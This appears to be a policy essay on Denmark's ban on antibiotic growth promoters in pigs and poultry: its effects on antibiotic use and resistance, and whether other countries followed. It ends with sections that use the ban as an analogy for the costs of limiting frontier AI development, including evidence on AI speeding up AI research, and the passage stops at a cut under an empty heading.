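Antibiotic use in Danish animals fell between 2015 and 2022 but has since risen. *Summary DANMAP 2024* (Duarte, Pessoa and colleagues, 2025) reports that pigs received 73.4 tonnes in 2024, or 84% of all the antibiotics Danish vets prescribed. Use in pigs rose another 2% in 2025, to 74.9 tonnes, according to *Svineproduktionens løftebrud fortsætter* (2026), a press release from the animal welfare group Dyrenes Beskyttelse that quotes the latest DANMAP report. This was the third increase in a row, as B.T.'s *Højt forbrug af antibiotika i svinestalde bliver taget op af grisefirepart* (2026) also notes.

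The government wants an 8% cut in antibiotic use in pigs by the end of 2027, having missed an earlier target for 2023. The pig industry expects to reach the new target a year early, and cites prescription records showing that use fell in the first nine months of 2026 (Bønløkke, 2026, *L&F Sektor for Gris*). The fall is encouraging, but the industry has an interest in avoiding stricter rules, and full-year figures are not yet out.

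Between 2001 and 2025, antibiotic use per pig produced in Denmark fell, but use per weaner rose. WHO's figures for 2001 imply about 2.8 grams for each pig produced, compared with about 2.4 grams in 2025, or 17% less. However, Danish farmers now export more than half of their pigs as weaners, so the 2025 figure leaves out any treatment those pigs receive later abroad. Weaners give a fairer comparison because nearly all Danish pigs still spend that stage in Denmark. Their antibiotic use rose from 27.9 tonnes in 2001 to 43.75 tonnes in 2025, which is about 20% more per pig.

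Some of that increase could reflect a change in the mix of drugs, since some work at much lower doses than others. But the share of weaners under treatment has not fallen. Duarte and colleagues estimate that 11.6% were under treatment on any given day in 2024, close to WHO's estimate for 2001, although the two calculations use different standard doses. Danish farmers still rely heavily on antibiotics to get pigs through weaning, a quarter of a century after they stopped using growth promoters.

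The EU's June 2022 ban on medicinal zinc oxide, imposed over environmental concerns, probably made this worse. Many farmers had been using zinc oxide to prevent diarrhoea in newly weaned pigs. *The effect of the discontinued use of zinc oxide on antimicrobial usage* analysed monthly prescription records from Danish farms between 2018 and 2023. Antibiotic use in weaners rose by about 5% in the first five months after farms stopped using zinc oxide, and by about 17% after that.

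The loss of zinc oxide may not have caused the whole increase. Farmers Weekly reports that antibiotic use rose by 17% on farms that had used zinc oxide and by 19% on farms that had not. If the loss were the only cause, use on the second group should have stayed about the same. DTU National Food Institute (2024) points out that farmers were also raising more piglets, and that the rules on doses and length of treatment changed at about the same time. Extra piglets can explain a rise in tonnes, but not a rise in doses per pig per day, which the study measured. The rule changes are a more plausible explanation because they affected every farm. Disease may also have spread from farms that had lost zinc oxide to farms that bought their pigs.

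Farmers and vets appear to have partly adapted. According to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), they first turned to neomycin, an aminoglycoside, but bacteria quickly became resistant and vets moved to related drugs. Duarte and colleagues report that aminoglycoside use fell by 4.1% in 2024. EFSA's *Reduced levels of zinc for weaners* (2026) still finds signs of growing resistance and reports that at least two countries now use more antibiotics in weaned pigs.

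Much of this use may be avoidable. DTU National Food Institute's *Antibiotic Use and Resistance in Danish Pig Production* (2026) reports that two-fifths of weaner herds gave up zinc oxide without using more antibiotics, and that some conventional herds use almost none. The quarter of herds with the highest use still use six times as much as the quarter with the lowest. Dyrenes Beskyttelse says Sweden, which has stricter welfare rules, uses about a quarter as much as Denmark. The group blames early weaning and crowding, which it campaigns against, but the variation between Danish herds suggests that management also matters a great deal.

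### Resistance in animals

The ban reduced resistance most clearly in enterococci. This was expected, because most growth promoters acted mainly on Gram-positive bacteria, one of the two main groups of bacteria. Enterococci belong to that group, while *E. coli*, *Salmonella* and *Campylobacter* belong to the other, Gram-negative bacteria.

Before the bans, 60% to 80% of the *Enterococcus faecium* that DANMAP's scientists collected from broilers resisted avoparcin, virginiamycin or avilamycin. According to WHO, resistance to the three drugs fell to between 5% and 35% after farmers stopped using them.

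In pigs, resistance fell most after farmers stopped using tylosin to promote growth. In 1997 about 80% of *E. faecium* from slaughtered pigs resisted erythromycin, a related drug used in people. After the change, less than 20% did. Resistance to virginiamycin also fell.

Avoparcin resistance fell more slowly in pigs. It stayed at about 15% to 20% for several years after the 1995 ban (the 70% to 90% sometimes reported for pigs is wrong). WHO attributes this to another antibiotic, tylosin, which farmers were still giving to pigs. Many of the bacteria that resisted avoparcin also resisted tylosin, so using tylosin helped them survive, an effect called co-selection. Avoparcin resistance declined only when farmers also cut their use of tylosin. A ban on one drug can therefore fail to reduce resistance because another drug remains legal.

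These results are fairly reliable. The slaughterhouses that supplied the samples handled 98% of Danish broilers and 95% of Danish pigs, and the laboratories used the same methods throughout. They tested bacteria chosen at random from each sample, which gives a fair estimate of how common resistance is but can miss resistant strains present in small numbers.

Denmark had no comparison group, so other changes on farms could in principle explain the decline. But resistance to different drugs fell at different times, each time after farmers cut their use of the drug responsible. Resistance in *E. coli*, which most growth promoters did not affect, did not fall similarly. A general improvement in hygiene would not easily produce that pattern.

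Meat from shops provides weaker evidence. Resistance to avoparcin, virginiamycin and avilamycin fell significantly in *E. faecium* from chicken, but bacteria from pork showed no consistent trend. There were few samples of either meat.

Results from other countries are mixed. By April 2025 researchers had published 40 evaluations of how a government policy affected antibiotic use or resistance in farm animals, or resistance in people. Of these, 37 only compared results before and after the policy, without a comparison group. All 14 evaluations that measured antibiotic use found a decrease. Resistance in animals fell in 14 of the 28 that measured it, fell for only some bacteria or drugs in 11, and did not change in three.

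Those counts probably make the policies look more effective than they were, because researchers are more likely to publish a success than a failure. Most of the studies also had a serious risk of bias. On the other hand, many of them tracked results only briefly, and resistance can take years to decline. In some bacteria it may hardly decline at all, because it does little to hinder their growth or survival. In Quebec, for example, the share of *E. coli* on dairy farms that resisted several drugs fell only from 83% to 71% in the four years after the province restricted the most important antibiotics.

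China's 2017 ban on colistin as a feed additive had much larger effects. Doctors reserve colistin for infections that resist most other drugs. After the ban, the prevalence of a colistin-resistance gene in animals fell by 40 to 80 percentage points. In some groups of pigs, it fell from over 80% of samples to under 10%.

### Resistance in people

The Danish evidence on people is much more limited. Scientists at the Statens Serum Institut, Denmark's public health institute, tested enterococci from healthy volunteers in 1996 and 2002. WHO relied on the following results, which show how many of the bacteria were resistant.

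| Bacterium | Drug | 1996 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. faecium* | Quinupristin-dalfopristin | 7 of 24 | 0 of 19 |
| *E. faecium* | Vancomycin | 0 of 24 | 0 of 19 |
| *E. faecium* | Avilamycin | 0 of 15 | 3 of 19 |
| *E. faecalis* | Erythromycin | 8 of 97 | 10 of 27 |

Resistance to quinupristin-dalfopristin, a relative of virginiamycin used in people, fell (first row), as supporters of the ban would hope. A drop this large would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. But resistance to erythromycin rose (last row), and that increase is even less likely to be chance. The WHO panel thought the increase might reflect the extra tylosin that vets were prescribing for pigs, and added that erythromycin is not an important drug against these infections.

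Both results are weak evidence, because the samples were small and it is unclear how well the volunteers represented the population. The second row also cannot be used to measure the effect of the avoparcin ban, because no vancomycin-resistant bacteria were found in either year.

Danish hospitals had few infections of this kind before or after the bans. The WHO panel considered the bans successful because they left animals with fewer resistant bacteria that might later cause such infections. That is a reasonable standard for a precaution, but nobody can say how many infections the bans prevented.

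Better evidence of a human benefit comes from China and Germany. After China's colistin ban, the share of human samples with resistance fell from 15–20% to under 5%. In Germany, resistance among a group of human gut bacteria fell by 15 to 30 percentage points after restrictions on oxytetracycline. These were before-and-after comparisons too, so other changes may have contributed.

The effects in the United States were smaller. California restricted some antibiotics in livestock in 2018, and resistance to one important group of drugs, the extended-spectrum cephalosporins, then fell by 7.1% in people. Resistance to three other groups did not change. A study of federal rules that ended the use of medically important antibiotics to promote growth found no change in how common resistance genes were in bacteria from animals and people.

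The results in China and California may differ because of what people were exposed to before the restrictions. Colistin resistance was extremely common in Chinese pigs, so removing the drug from feed could have a visible effect. California's law also covered only one state, whose residents eat meat from all over the country.

### Whether the replacement drugs were worse

Hayes and Jensen argued in *Choices* that the Danish ban might have done the opposite of what the government intended. Doctors seldom use the growth promoters that farmers gave up, they wrote, but often use the tetracyclines, penicillins and macrolides that vets prescribed instead. They also noted that more *Salmonella* and *Campylobacter* infections in Danes were resistant to tetracycline in 2001, though they acknowledged that nobody had proved a link with farm use.

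A WHO panel agreed with part of this. Tetracycline resistance increased in *Salmonella* from Danish pigs, and the panel thought the extra treatment was a likely cause. It also thought Danish pork was a likely source of the resistant infections that people caught in Denmark.

But tetracycline use cannot be the whole explanation, because *E. coli* in the same pigs showed no such increase. Sulfonamide resistance also rose in human *Salmonella* infections, even though farmers were using less of those drugs. The spread of particular resistant strains accounts for some of the change, at least in the late 1990s.

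The medical harm was probably small as well. Danish doctors did not use tetracycline to treat *Salmonella*, so resistance did not deprive patients of a treatment. Resistance could still cause some extra infections, because a person taking tetracycline for another illness is more likely to catch a resistant strain.

The critics' choice of starting year also makes the substitution look worse. Tetracycline use more than doubled between 1998 and 2001, but it had been 36,500 kg in 1994, when farmers were also using growth promoters. By 2002 it had fallen to 24,300 kg.

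Tylosin is the most direct test of the critics' argument, because Danish farmers used it both to promote growth and to treat disease. Between 1996 and 2001, the total amount given to pigs fell by nearly 90%, from about 73,000 kg to 9,100 kg, because the end of routine use in feed outweighed an increase in veterinary prescriptions. Erythromycin resistance in enterococci from pigs also fell steeply.

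The critics have a stronger case on weaners. The main growth promoters for weaners in their last years of use were olaquindox and carbadox, which were not banned over resistance. Vets replaced them largely with tetracyclines, macrolides and aminoglycosides, all of which doctors use. For weaners, the switch may have done little for human health or even harmed it slightly. Most of the tylosin had gone to finishers, and the WHO panel thought that stopping it there probably did more to reduce resistance, partly because finishers are closer to slaughter. This supports Hayes and Jensen's own rule of thumb that ending use in finishers delivered most of the benefit.

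Resistance also depends on how farmers give the drugs. The DTU National Food Institute reports that an antibiotic in feed or water favours resistant bacteria more than the same amount given by injection. Dyrenes Beskyttelse says that treating weaners through their drinking water can mean treating 200 to 300 pigs at once. Treating a whole group this way is therefore a bigger concern than treating a few sick animals individually.

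Denmark later changed its rules to deal with farmers substituting one antibiotic for another. Since 2016 the yellow card scheme has counted some drugs more heavily than others when officials check whether a farm has used too much. Fluoroquinolones, cephalosporins and colistin count ten times, and tetracyclines one and a half times. This gives farmers a reason to choose less important drugs as well as to use less. The higher weight for tetracyclines is meant to slow the spread of a type of MRSA found in livestock, a bacterium that resists many common antibiotics and can infect people.

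### How much of the benefit stayed in Denmark

Danish farmers bore the cost of the ban, but much of any health benefit went to people elsewhere. Denmark exported most of its pork and, around 2001, about half of its poultry. If resistant bacteria reach people mainly through meat, cleaner Danish pork mostly protected people in the countries that imported it. Denmark kept more of the benefit from reducing infection by other routes, such as direct contact between farm workers and animals.

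Imports also supplied about 10% of the pork and 27% of the poultry that Danes ate, according to WHO. Some of this meat came from countries that had restricted growth promoters later or not at all, so a Danish ban could not remove all the risk from food. Danish and imported meat still differ in other kinds of resistance. DTU National Food Institute's *DANMAP 2024 shows low resistance in Danish chicken meat* (2025) contrasts the low levels in Danish chicken with concerns about imported meat.

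Travellers also bring back resistant bacteria. Duarte and colleagues studied *Campylobacter jejuni*, the most common cause of *Campylobacter* infections in Denmark. In 2024, 54% of samples from people who had recently been abroad were resistant to both ciprofloxacin and tetracycline, compared with 20% of samples from people who had not. Travellers made up about a fifth of the patients tested but roughly two-fifths of those whose bacteria resisted both drugs.

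These figures are only a rough guide to the effects of the growth promoter bans, because the bans did not concern ciprofloxacin. A country can still control much of this resistance at home. Most of the patients with doubly resistant bacteria had not travelled in the week before they fell ill, and 16% of the samples from broilers had the same combination of resistances. Some of the domestic cases will have come from imported food, but Danish farms are a plausible source of others.

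How the benefits are split between the home country and other countries also depends on the kind of resistance. Denmark greatly reduced resistance to growth promoters in its own animals within a few years, without needing other countries' help. It had much less control over resistant strains that emerged abroad and arrived in people or food. Resistance also develops in hospitals and among patients at home, since people still receive more than a third of the antibiotics prescribed in Denmark.

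Nobody has estimated how much of Denmark's health benefit came from acting alone. The EU's 1999 bans make that almost impossible to work out, because they reduced the same hazard in neighbouring countries and in much of the meat Denmark imported. The decline of resistance in Danish animals is good evidence that a national ban can work on the farms it covers. Any benefit to Danish patients was probably smaller, and it depended partly on what other countries did.

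## Whether other countries followed

Other countries restricted growth promoters too, but most took decades. The EU banned most of the drugs 13 years after Sweden did, and took another seven years to ban the rest. The United States and China took more than 30 years.

| Date | Where | What changed | Years after Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Sweden | Ban on all growth promoters | – |
| 1995–1999 | Denmark | Farmers stop using the drugs in stages | 9–13 |
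| 1999 and 2006 | EU | Bans on most growth promoters, then on the last four | 13 and 20 |
| 1997–2011 | South Korea | Four rounds of bans on antibiotics in feed | 11–25 |
| January 2017 | United States | End of growth promotion with medically important antibiotics | 31 |
| 2020 | China | Ban on growth promoters in feed | 34 |

The dates alone don't show that later countries copied earlier ones. All of them had access to the same warnings about resistance, from the Swann committee's in 1969 to WHO's global principles on antimicrobials in food animals in 2000. A country that acted in 2011 or 2017 might have done so even if Sweden and Denmark never had.

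### Sweden's entry into the EU

Sweden's ban had mixed results, so the case for copying it was not obvious. Hayes and colleagues report that deaths among newly weaned pigs rose by about 1.5 percentage points and that the pigs took about a week longer to reach 25 kg. Swedish shoppers paid roughly $7.67 more per pig, about half because of the ban and half because of the new animal welfare law. But antibiotic use in animals fell by almost half in the first year, and by 1998 it was 30% of its 1984 level.

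Sweden's neighbours waited almost a decade to follow. Norway and Denmark both banned avoparcin in 1995, and Norwegian farmers had given up the other growth promoters by the end of the 1990s.

Sweden had more influence after it joined the EU in 1995, because the EU had to decide what to do about Sweden's stricter rules before the country's exemption expired. In 1998 the Council banned four of the drugs, which brought the rest of the bloc closer to Sweden's position.

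This is the clearest case of an early restriction spreading to other countries, but it depended on unusual circumstances. Sweden was joining a bloc with common rules, where it had a vote and allies, and a deadline forced a decision. But if the Council had followed its scientific advisers on virginiamycin, Sweden might have had to give up part of its own ban.

### Denmark as an example to others

A country that goes second can avoid some of the first one's expensive mistakes, and Denmark's antibiotic ban made the policy look cheaper than Sweden's had. Swedish farmers had restricted their pigs' feed throughout the growing period, which requires enough trough space for all the pigs to eat at once. Danish farmers restricted it only briefly after weaning, so they could put temporary troughs in the existing pens. After seeing this, Hayes and colleagues removed the cost of permanent troughs from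 their forecast for the United States.

It is harder to show that the Danish results persuaded governments outside Europe. In a project the American pork industry commissioned, Hayes and colleagues found arguments in Denmark both for and against a ban. A ban looked easy for finishing pigs but hard for newly weaned ones, and they estimated that a full ban would cost American producers more than $700 million over ten years.

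South Korea shows how hard it is to trace this kind of influence. The government scientist 임 (2011) lists four rounds of bans in *배합사료에성장촉진항생제사용금지 영향평가* (an assessment of banning growth promoters in feed), published in a journal for Korean vets. The government banned six drugs in 1997, 28 in 2005, seven in 2009 and nine in July 2011. After that, the only antimicrobials farmers could still buy in ready-mixed feed were nine coccidiostats.

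The first Korean ban came before Danish farmers had stopped using most growth promoters, so Denmark's results cannot explain it, though they could have influenced the later bans. 임 summarises WHO's review of Denmark in detail, but wrote five months after the last Korean ban, mainly to help vets prepare for its effects. 임 advises vets to watch for more gut disease after weaning and more therapeutic use of antibiotics, and warns that countries without Denmark's advanced farms could get very different results. Korean officials clearly studied the Danish experience, but there is no evidence that they acted because of it.

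The EU also tried to persuade others directly. In 2011 the European Parliament called for work towards an international ban and wanted the EU to raise the subject in talks with the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service. American policy changed in 2017, but mainly because of domestic pressure.

### Pressure from buyers and export markets

Large buyers can impose a restriction without waiting for a government. McDonald's announced limits on antibiotic use by its direct suppliers in 2003, almost 14 years before the American rules changed. By 2016, according to Jensen, the chicken producer Perdue had stopped nearly all antibiotic use in its birds. Chick-fil-A, Chipotle and Subway had announced limits on antibiotic use in the chicken they bought, and Walmart sold meat raised without antibiotics as a speciality.

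Most of these commitments concerned chicken, where the Danish ban also cost least. Buyers may therefore have spread the restriction mainly where farmers could adopt it cheaply. Jensen attributes the commitments to consumer demand. European bans may have helped make American consumers aware of the issue, but nobody has measured the effect.

Fear of losing export markets might also lead countries to copy a ban. The Congressional Research Service considered this possibility in 2011, when two of America's main competitors in meat exports, the EU and New Zealand, had already banned growth promoters at home. If importing countries started to demand meat produced without growth promoters, those competitors would be ready to supply it. Brazil, Argentina, Uruguay and Australia had no such bans, but they raised many of their animals on grass and so might have found it easy to comply.

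At the time, American exporters had little to lose. The EU bought only 3% to 4% of their beef, pork and poultry. South Korea took about 6% of their beef exports and 8% of their pork exports, and its ban did not clearly apply to imports. In its notice to the WTO, the Korean government said the ban could affect trade in animal feed but did not mention meat. The main risk was that Japan and Taiwan would follow Korea and that all three would reject meat from treated animals. Together they bought 26% of American beef exports and 43% of American pork exports in 2008, worth about $2.5 billion.

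The Congressional Research Service did not conclude that the United States should therefore adopt a ban. It thought higher production costs could also reduce exports, and noted that the country had no system for certifying that exported meat came from animals raised without the drugs. American beef was a discouraging precedent, since the EU accepted beef from cattle raised without growth hormones, but years later American exporters were still selling much less there than before the EU's hormone ban.

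Japan and Taiwan had not made such a demand by 2011, so export losses were at most a future threat when American officials began to change the rules in 2013. The EU did not adopt the law behind its own import rule until 2018, too late to influence those officials.

Thailand is a better example of export markets encouraging change. Soubeyran reports in *Stop using antibiotics to fatten livestock* that antibiotic use in Thai livestock more than halved between 2017 and 2019. The government required vets to approve any antibiotics in feed and put every feed mill under veterinary supervision. It also offered voluntary certificates for meat raised without antibiotics or with antibiotics used responsibly, which gave exporters a reason to do more than the law required. But the regulations and certificates came in at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to foreign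 buyers.

### The American change of 2017

American regulators considered restricting growth promoters before Sweden did. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to withdraw approval for some uses of penicillin and tetracyclines in feed, but it never did. Legislators introduced bills to end non-medical use of important antibiotics in every Congress from 2001 to 2012, but none became law.

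In 2013 the FDA asked drug makers to remove growth promotion from the labels of medically important antibiotics, and they all agreed. The manufacturers acted voluntarily, but the label changes were binding on farmers, who could no longer legally use these drugs for growth from January 2017. Farmers also needed a vet's authorisation to give the drugs in feed or water.

This restriction was much narrower than the European one. The FDA did not class bacitracin or bambermycins as medically important, so farmers could keep using them to promote growth. They could also still give medically important antibiotics to healthy animals to prevent disease, if a vet agreed. Before 2017, some drugs were labelled for both growth promotion and disease prevention, so a farmer could in principle keep using the same drug and give a different reason.

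Sales figures cannot fully separate the two uses, because when a product has approved doses for both, the amount sold doesn't show why farmers gave it. Other countries have the same problem, according to the World Organisation for Animal Health's *Annual Report on Antimicrobial Agents Intended for Use in Animals* (2025).

Even so, American farmers stopped some of their growth promotion rather than relabeling all of it as prevention. The FDA's annual reports show that sales of medically important antibiotics for food animals fell from 9.7 million kg in 2015 to 8.4 million in 2016 and 5.6 million in 2017. In 2017, sales fell by about 35% for pigs and 47% for chickens. The larger fall for chickens suggests that buyers' demands mattered as well as the new rule. Total sales then rose to about 6 million kg in 2018 and stayed close to that level through 2023. Some of the remaining sales may have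 been for growth promotion labeled as prevention, but nobody can tell how much because the United States has no equivalent of Denmark's prescription database.

Pig production did not visibly suffer. According to the US Department of Agriculture, American pork production rose by nearly 3% in 2017 and was about 11% higher in 2019 than in 2016. The average litter grew from about 10.5 pigs to about 11 over the same period. But litter size is a poor test because it counts pigs only up to weaning, and the Danish losses came just after weaning.

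These figures don't refute the forecast by Hayes and colleagues that production would be 1.4% lower in the first year of a ban, and 2.8% lower in the second, than without one. Production was already growing for other reasons, and companies opened large new slaughterhouses in 2017. The totals could easily hide a loss of that size, as they could in Denmark.

The cost forecast of $4.50 per pig is just as hard to check. Hayes and colleagues assumed that feed for the finishing stage cost $65 per pig, so a 7% change in feed prices would have had about the same effect on a farmer's costs. More importantly, they were forecasting a ban on all growth promoters, whereas American farmers kept some of those drugs and could still use the others to prevent disease. That probably spared them much of the trouble Danish farmers had with weaners. The American change is good evidence that a large exporter can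 accept a partial restriction without a visible loss of output, but it provides little evidence of what a stricter one would have cost.

### China's reasons for acting

China had a strong health reason of its own to act. In 2015, scientists there reported that bacteria could pass one another a gene for resistance to colistin, a last-resort drug. The government banned colistin in feed in 2017.

In July 2019 the agriculture ministry extended the policy to the other growth promoters, except traditional Chinese medicines. It withdrew approval for the banned products from January 2020 and gave feed companies until that July to stop making feed that contained them. Officials may have drawn on the European experience when designing the ban, but the colistin discovery explains it more directly. Fear of losing pork exports is an unlikely motive, because China imports far more pork than it exports.

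The ban's effect on Chinese farms is almost impossible to measure. African swine fever had recently destroyed a large part of the country's pig herd, and farmers were rebuilding it, often on bigger and more modern farms, just as China withdrew the drugs.

### Countries that still use growth promoters

About one in five members of the World Organisation for Animal Health still use antibiotics to promote growth, its director general, Soubeyran, wrote at the end of November 2026. In the organisation's 2025 report, 157 countries and territories responded to a survey between September 2023 and May 2024. Of these, 34 reported the practice, 112 said they did not use growth promoters, and 11 did not know.

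The number of countries reporting that they use antibiotics to boost animal growth has fallen, though more slowly in recent years. Euromeat News' *Antibiotics still used to boost animal growth, says OIE* reports that it dropped from 60 to 45 between two earlier rounds of the survey, the second of which covered 2015 to 2017. It took six more rounds to fall to 34. The comparison is approximate because different countries take part each time and governments supply their own data.

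Of the 34 countries, 19 are in the Americas, nine are in Asia and the Pacific and six are in Africa. No European country reported any use. Bacitracin was the most common drug, used in 19 countries, followed by tylosin in 15 and avilamycin and flavophospholipol in 14 each. Eleven countries used virginiamycin, and one still used avoparcin, almost 30 years after Denmark banned it. Eight used colistin, down from 13 in 2016.

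International commitments have not been enough to end the use of growth promoters. In 2016 the organisation's members agreed to phase them out unless they had carried out a risk analysis, but the organisation cannot enforce the agreement. More than half of the countries that still use the drugs have no law on the subject. Another 37 countries say they don't use growth promoters but have no law against them, so farmers there could legally start again.

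The count also gives a small island the same weight as a major meat exporter, and WOAH does not name the countries. So it can't show how much of the world's meat still comes from animals given growth promoters, or how much competition European farmers face from producers who use them. The countries that still allow growth promoters may also find it harder to stop than Denmark did. Soubeyran writes that some farmers use the drugs to increase profits, but others, in low- and middle-income countries, rely on them because they lack vets and good animal care.

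## What a frontier AI limit would cost, and why the form of the cost matters

The growth promoter bans added about 1% to the cost of raising a Danish pig, and farmers bore almost all of that cost. A limit on frontier AI could hurt more people in more ways. Developers could lose revenue, the people and businesses that use their models could lose productivity, and the country could lose military or political power to its rivals. Some of these losses could occur without the others, so users may barely notice a limit that severely hurts their country's developers.

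### Limiting development without limiting use

A country can stop its own developers and still let its people use foreign AI, just as Danes could keep eating pork from countries that allowed growth promoters. Most countries have no frontier developers and already import their most capable AI. A limit on development would cost them little revenue now, though they would give up some chance of building an industry later. A country that hosts the leading developers would lose more, because its companies would lose sales and its users would at first find no better AI abroad.

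Imports are a poorer substitute where power is at stake, because a foreign supplier can cut off access or keep its best models for itself. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), points out that AI companies already have unreleased models more powerful than the ones they sell. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is safer to rely on because nobody can take it back, but its developer still decides whether to publish the next one. Denmark didn't face this danger in the pork trade, since other countries gained no power over it by raising pigs faster.

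### Five kinds of limit

Proposals to limit AI range from paperwork to a complete halt. The table lists them from cheapest to most expensive, based on how each would work. Governments have tried only some of them.

| Limit | What a developer must do | Likely effect on its progress |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | Publish or file information about its models and their risks | Almost none |
| Testing before release | Have each model tested before selling it | Later sales, but research can continue |
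| Ban on particular capabilities | Keep a dangerous skill out of its models | Small, unless the skill is hard to separate from useful ones |
| Cap on training | Keep the computing used to train a model below a ceiling | Slower progress for as long as the cap lasts |
| Full stop | Train no model more capable than the existing ones | No progress until the stop ends |

The order could change with the details. A year of testing before every release might cost more than a generous cap on training.

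These limits also differ in whether the loss keeps growing. If every model has to wait two months for testing, customers get each one two months late, but the delay doesn't grow, so the loss is a level effect. A cap on training has a growth effect, because the developer falls further behind each year.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, gives figures in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that allow a rough estimate of how fast that would happen. She treats progress as the product of better methods and more computing power for training. She estimates that if computing power kept growing as before, methods would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. This implies that better methods used to account for between half and two-thirds of progress, and extra computing power for the rest. A cap that froze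 computing power for training but left research alone would therefore have cut the old pace by a third to a half. At that reduced pace, a three-month lead over a rival working at full pace would disappear in six to nine months.

A complete halt costs more per month, but if it has a firm end date, the loss may be a one-time one. The Danish pig records show an example of a one-time loss.

### How long the ban set pig farmers back

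Between 1997 and 2001, the time Danish pigs took to reach 100 kg fell by 2.4 days. Had the earlier trend of one day a year continued, it would have fallen by four. If the ban caused the whole 1.6-day shortfall, it delayed farmers' progress by about 1.6 years.

WHO said only that the ban "may have" had this effect, and the result depends heavily on how fast pigs had been improving. If they had been improving by half a day a year, the 2001 figure would show no loss. If they had been improving by a day and a half a year, the loss would be 3.6 days, or 2.4 years of progress.

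Data from two dates also cannot show whether the loss happened once or kept growing. The 2.4-day improvement could reflect a single setback followed by normal progress, or a permanently slower pace of 0.6 days a year, which would have brought the shortfall to four days by 2007. The early recovery in weaners' growth and the production record up to 2008 both favour a single setback.

Losing 1.6 years of progress cost farmers little because pigs improve slowly. A year of progress cut the time needed to raise a pig by only about 0.6%. The same delay would cost far more in an industry that improves quickly.

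### A one-year stop in AI

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

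Suppose a country stops its leading developers for a year while a rival three months behind keeps up its pace. The rival catches up after three months and is nine months ahead when the stop ends. The restricted developers' deficit is the length of the stop minus their original lead, so a two-month stop would have left them a month ahead.

The result therefore depends on the size of the lead, and estimates vary.

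- Raschka's own figure was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November. On that figure, a one-year stop would leave a deficit of about ten months.
- Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, which would make the deficit eight months.
- *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public data but eight to ten on private ones. With a ten-month lead, the deficit would be two months.

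Private tests may be the better guide, because developers cannot train their models on the questions. The lead may also be larger than any of these figures, since Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The rival may have done so too. The gap between open and proprietary models is also only a rough measure of the gap between two countries.

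Users would lose much less than developers, as long as they could buy from the rival. For the first three months, nobody would offer them anything better than what they already had. After that, the rival's models would improve as fast as the domestic ones used to, but would reach each level three months later than the domestic ones would have. Users would therefore be three months behind where they would have been, whether the stop lasted one year or five. Military and political power depends on the gap between countries, so the full nine-month deficit from a one-year stop would matter there.

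### When AI speeds up AI research

All of this assumes that progress continues at a steady pace. That was a reasonable assumption for pigs, because a pig that grows faster does almost nothing to speed up the breeding of the next one. But AI models now help researchers build their successors, so a developer that falls behind also has worse tools for catching up.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot test of how much a better model speeds up research. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make an AI training script run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 did in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covered only one well-defined task, so it cannot show the speedup for research as a whole.

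The best evidence on a whole company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's data on its models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

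The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the team analysed the tests. It falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent the rest of the work. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers.

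Even so, the figure is higher than informed observers expected. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Six weeks before METR's assessment, the documentation for another Anthropic model gave an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

Cotra argues that doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Her argument has three steps.

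1. Better methods are only one source of progress, so they must improve more than twice as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, she uses a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing stays the same, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much.
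3. Researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so keeping up a faster pace takes more and more work. She therefore puts the current speed-up of researchers at around ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. Cotra calls her own number very uncertain, and it rests on a deliberately simple model.

Her reasoning also suggests that the feedback is limited, because making researchers ten times faster only doubles the overall pace. The acceleration will continue only if each new model helps enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research. Cotra thinks it might, and says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period.

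OpenAI's internal data gives some reason for doubt. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's researchers write code faster and run more experiments with AI agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise by less than those measures, because research has many other bottlenecks. In later OpenAI figures, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents independently completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs AI models.

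*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such figures with popular forecasts of how long a task AI can complete with 80% reliability. Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times longer than Google did. The gap is consistent with METR's estimate, since agents that fail many tasks alone can still speed up the people supervising them, but it weakens the case for assuming that this acceleration will compound quickly.

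### How a one-time delay becomes a growing loss

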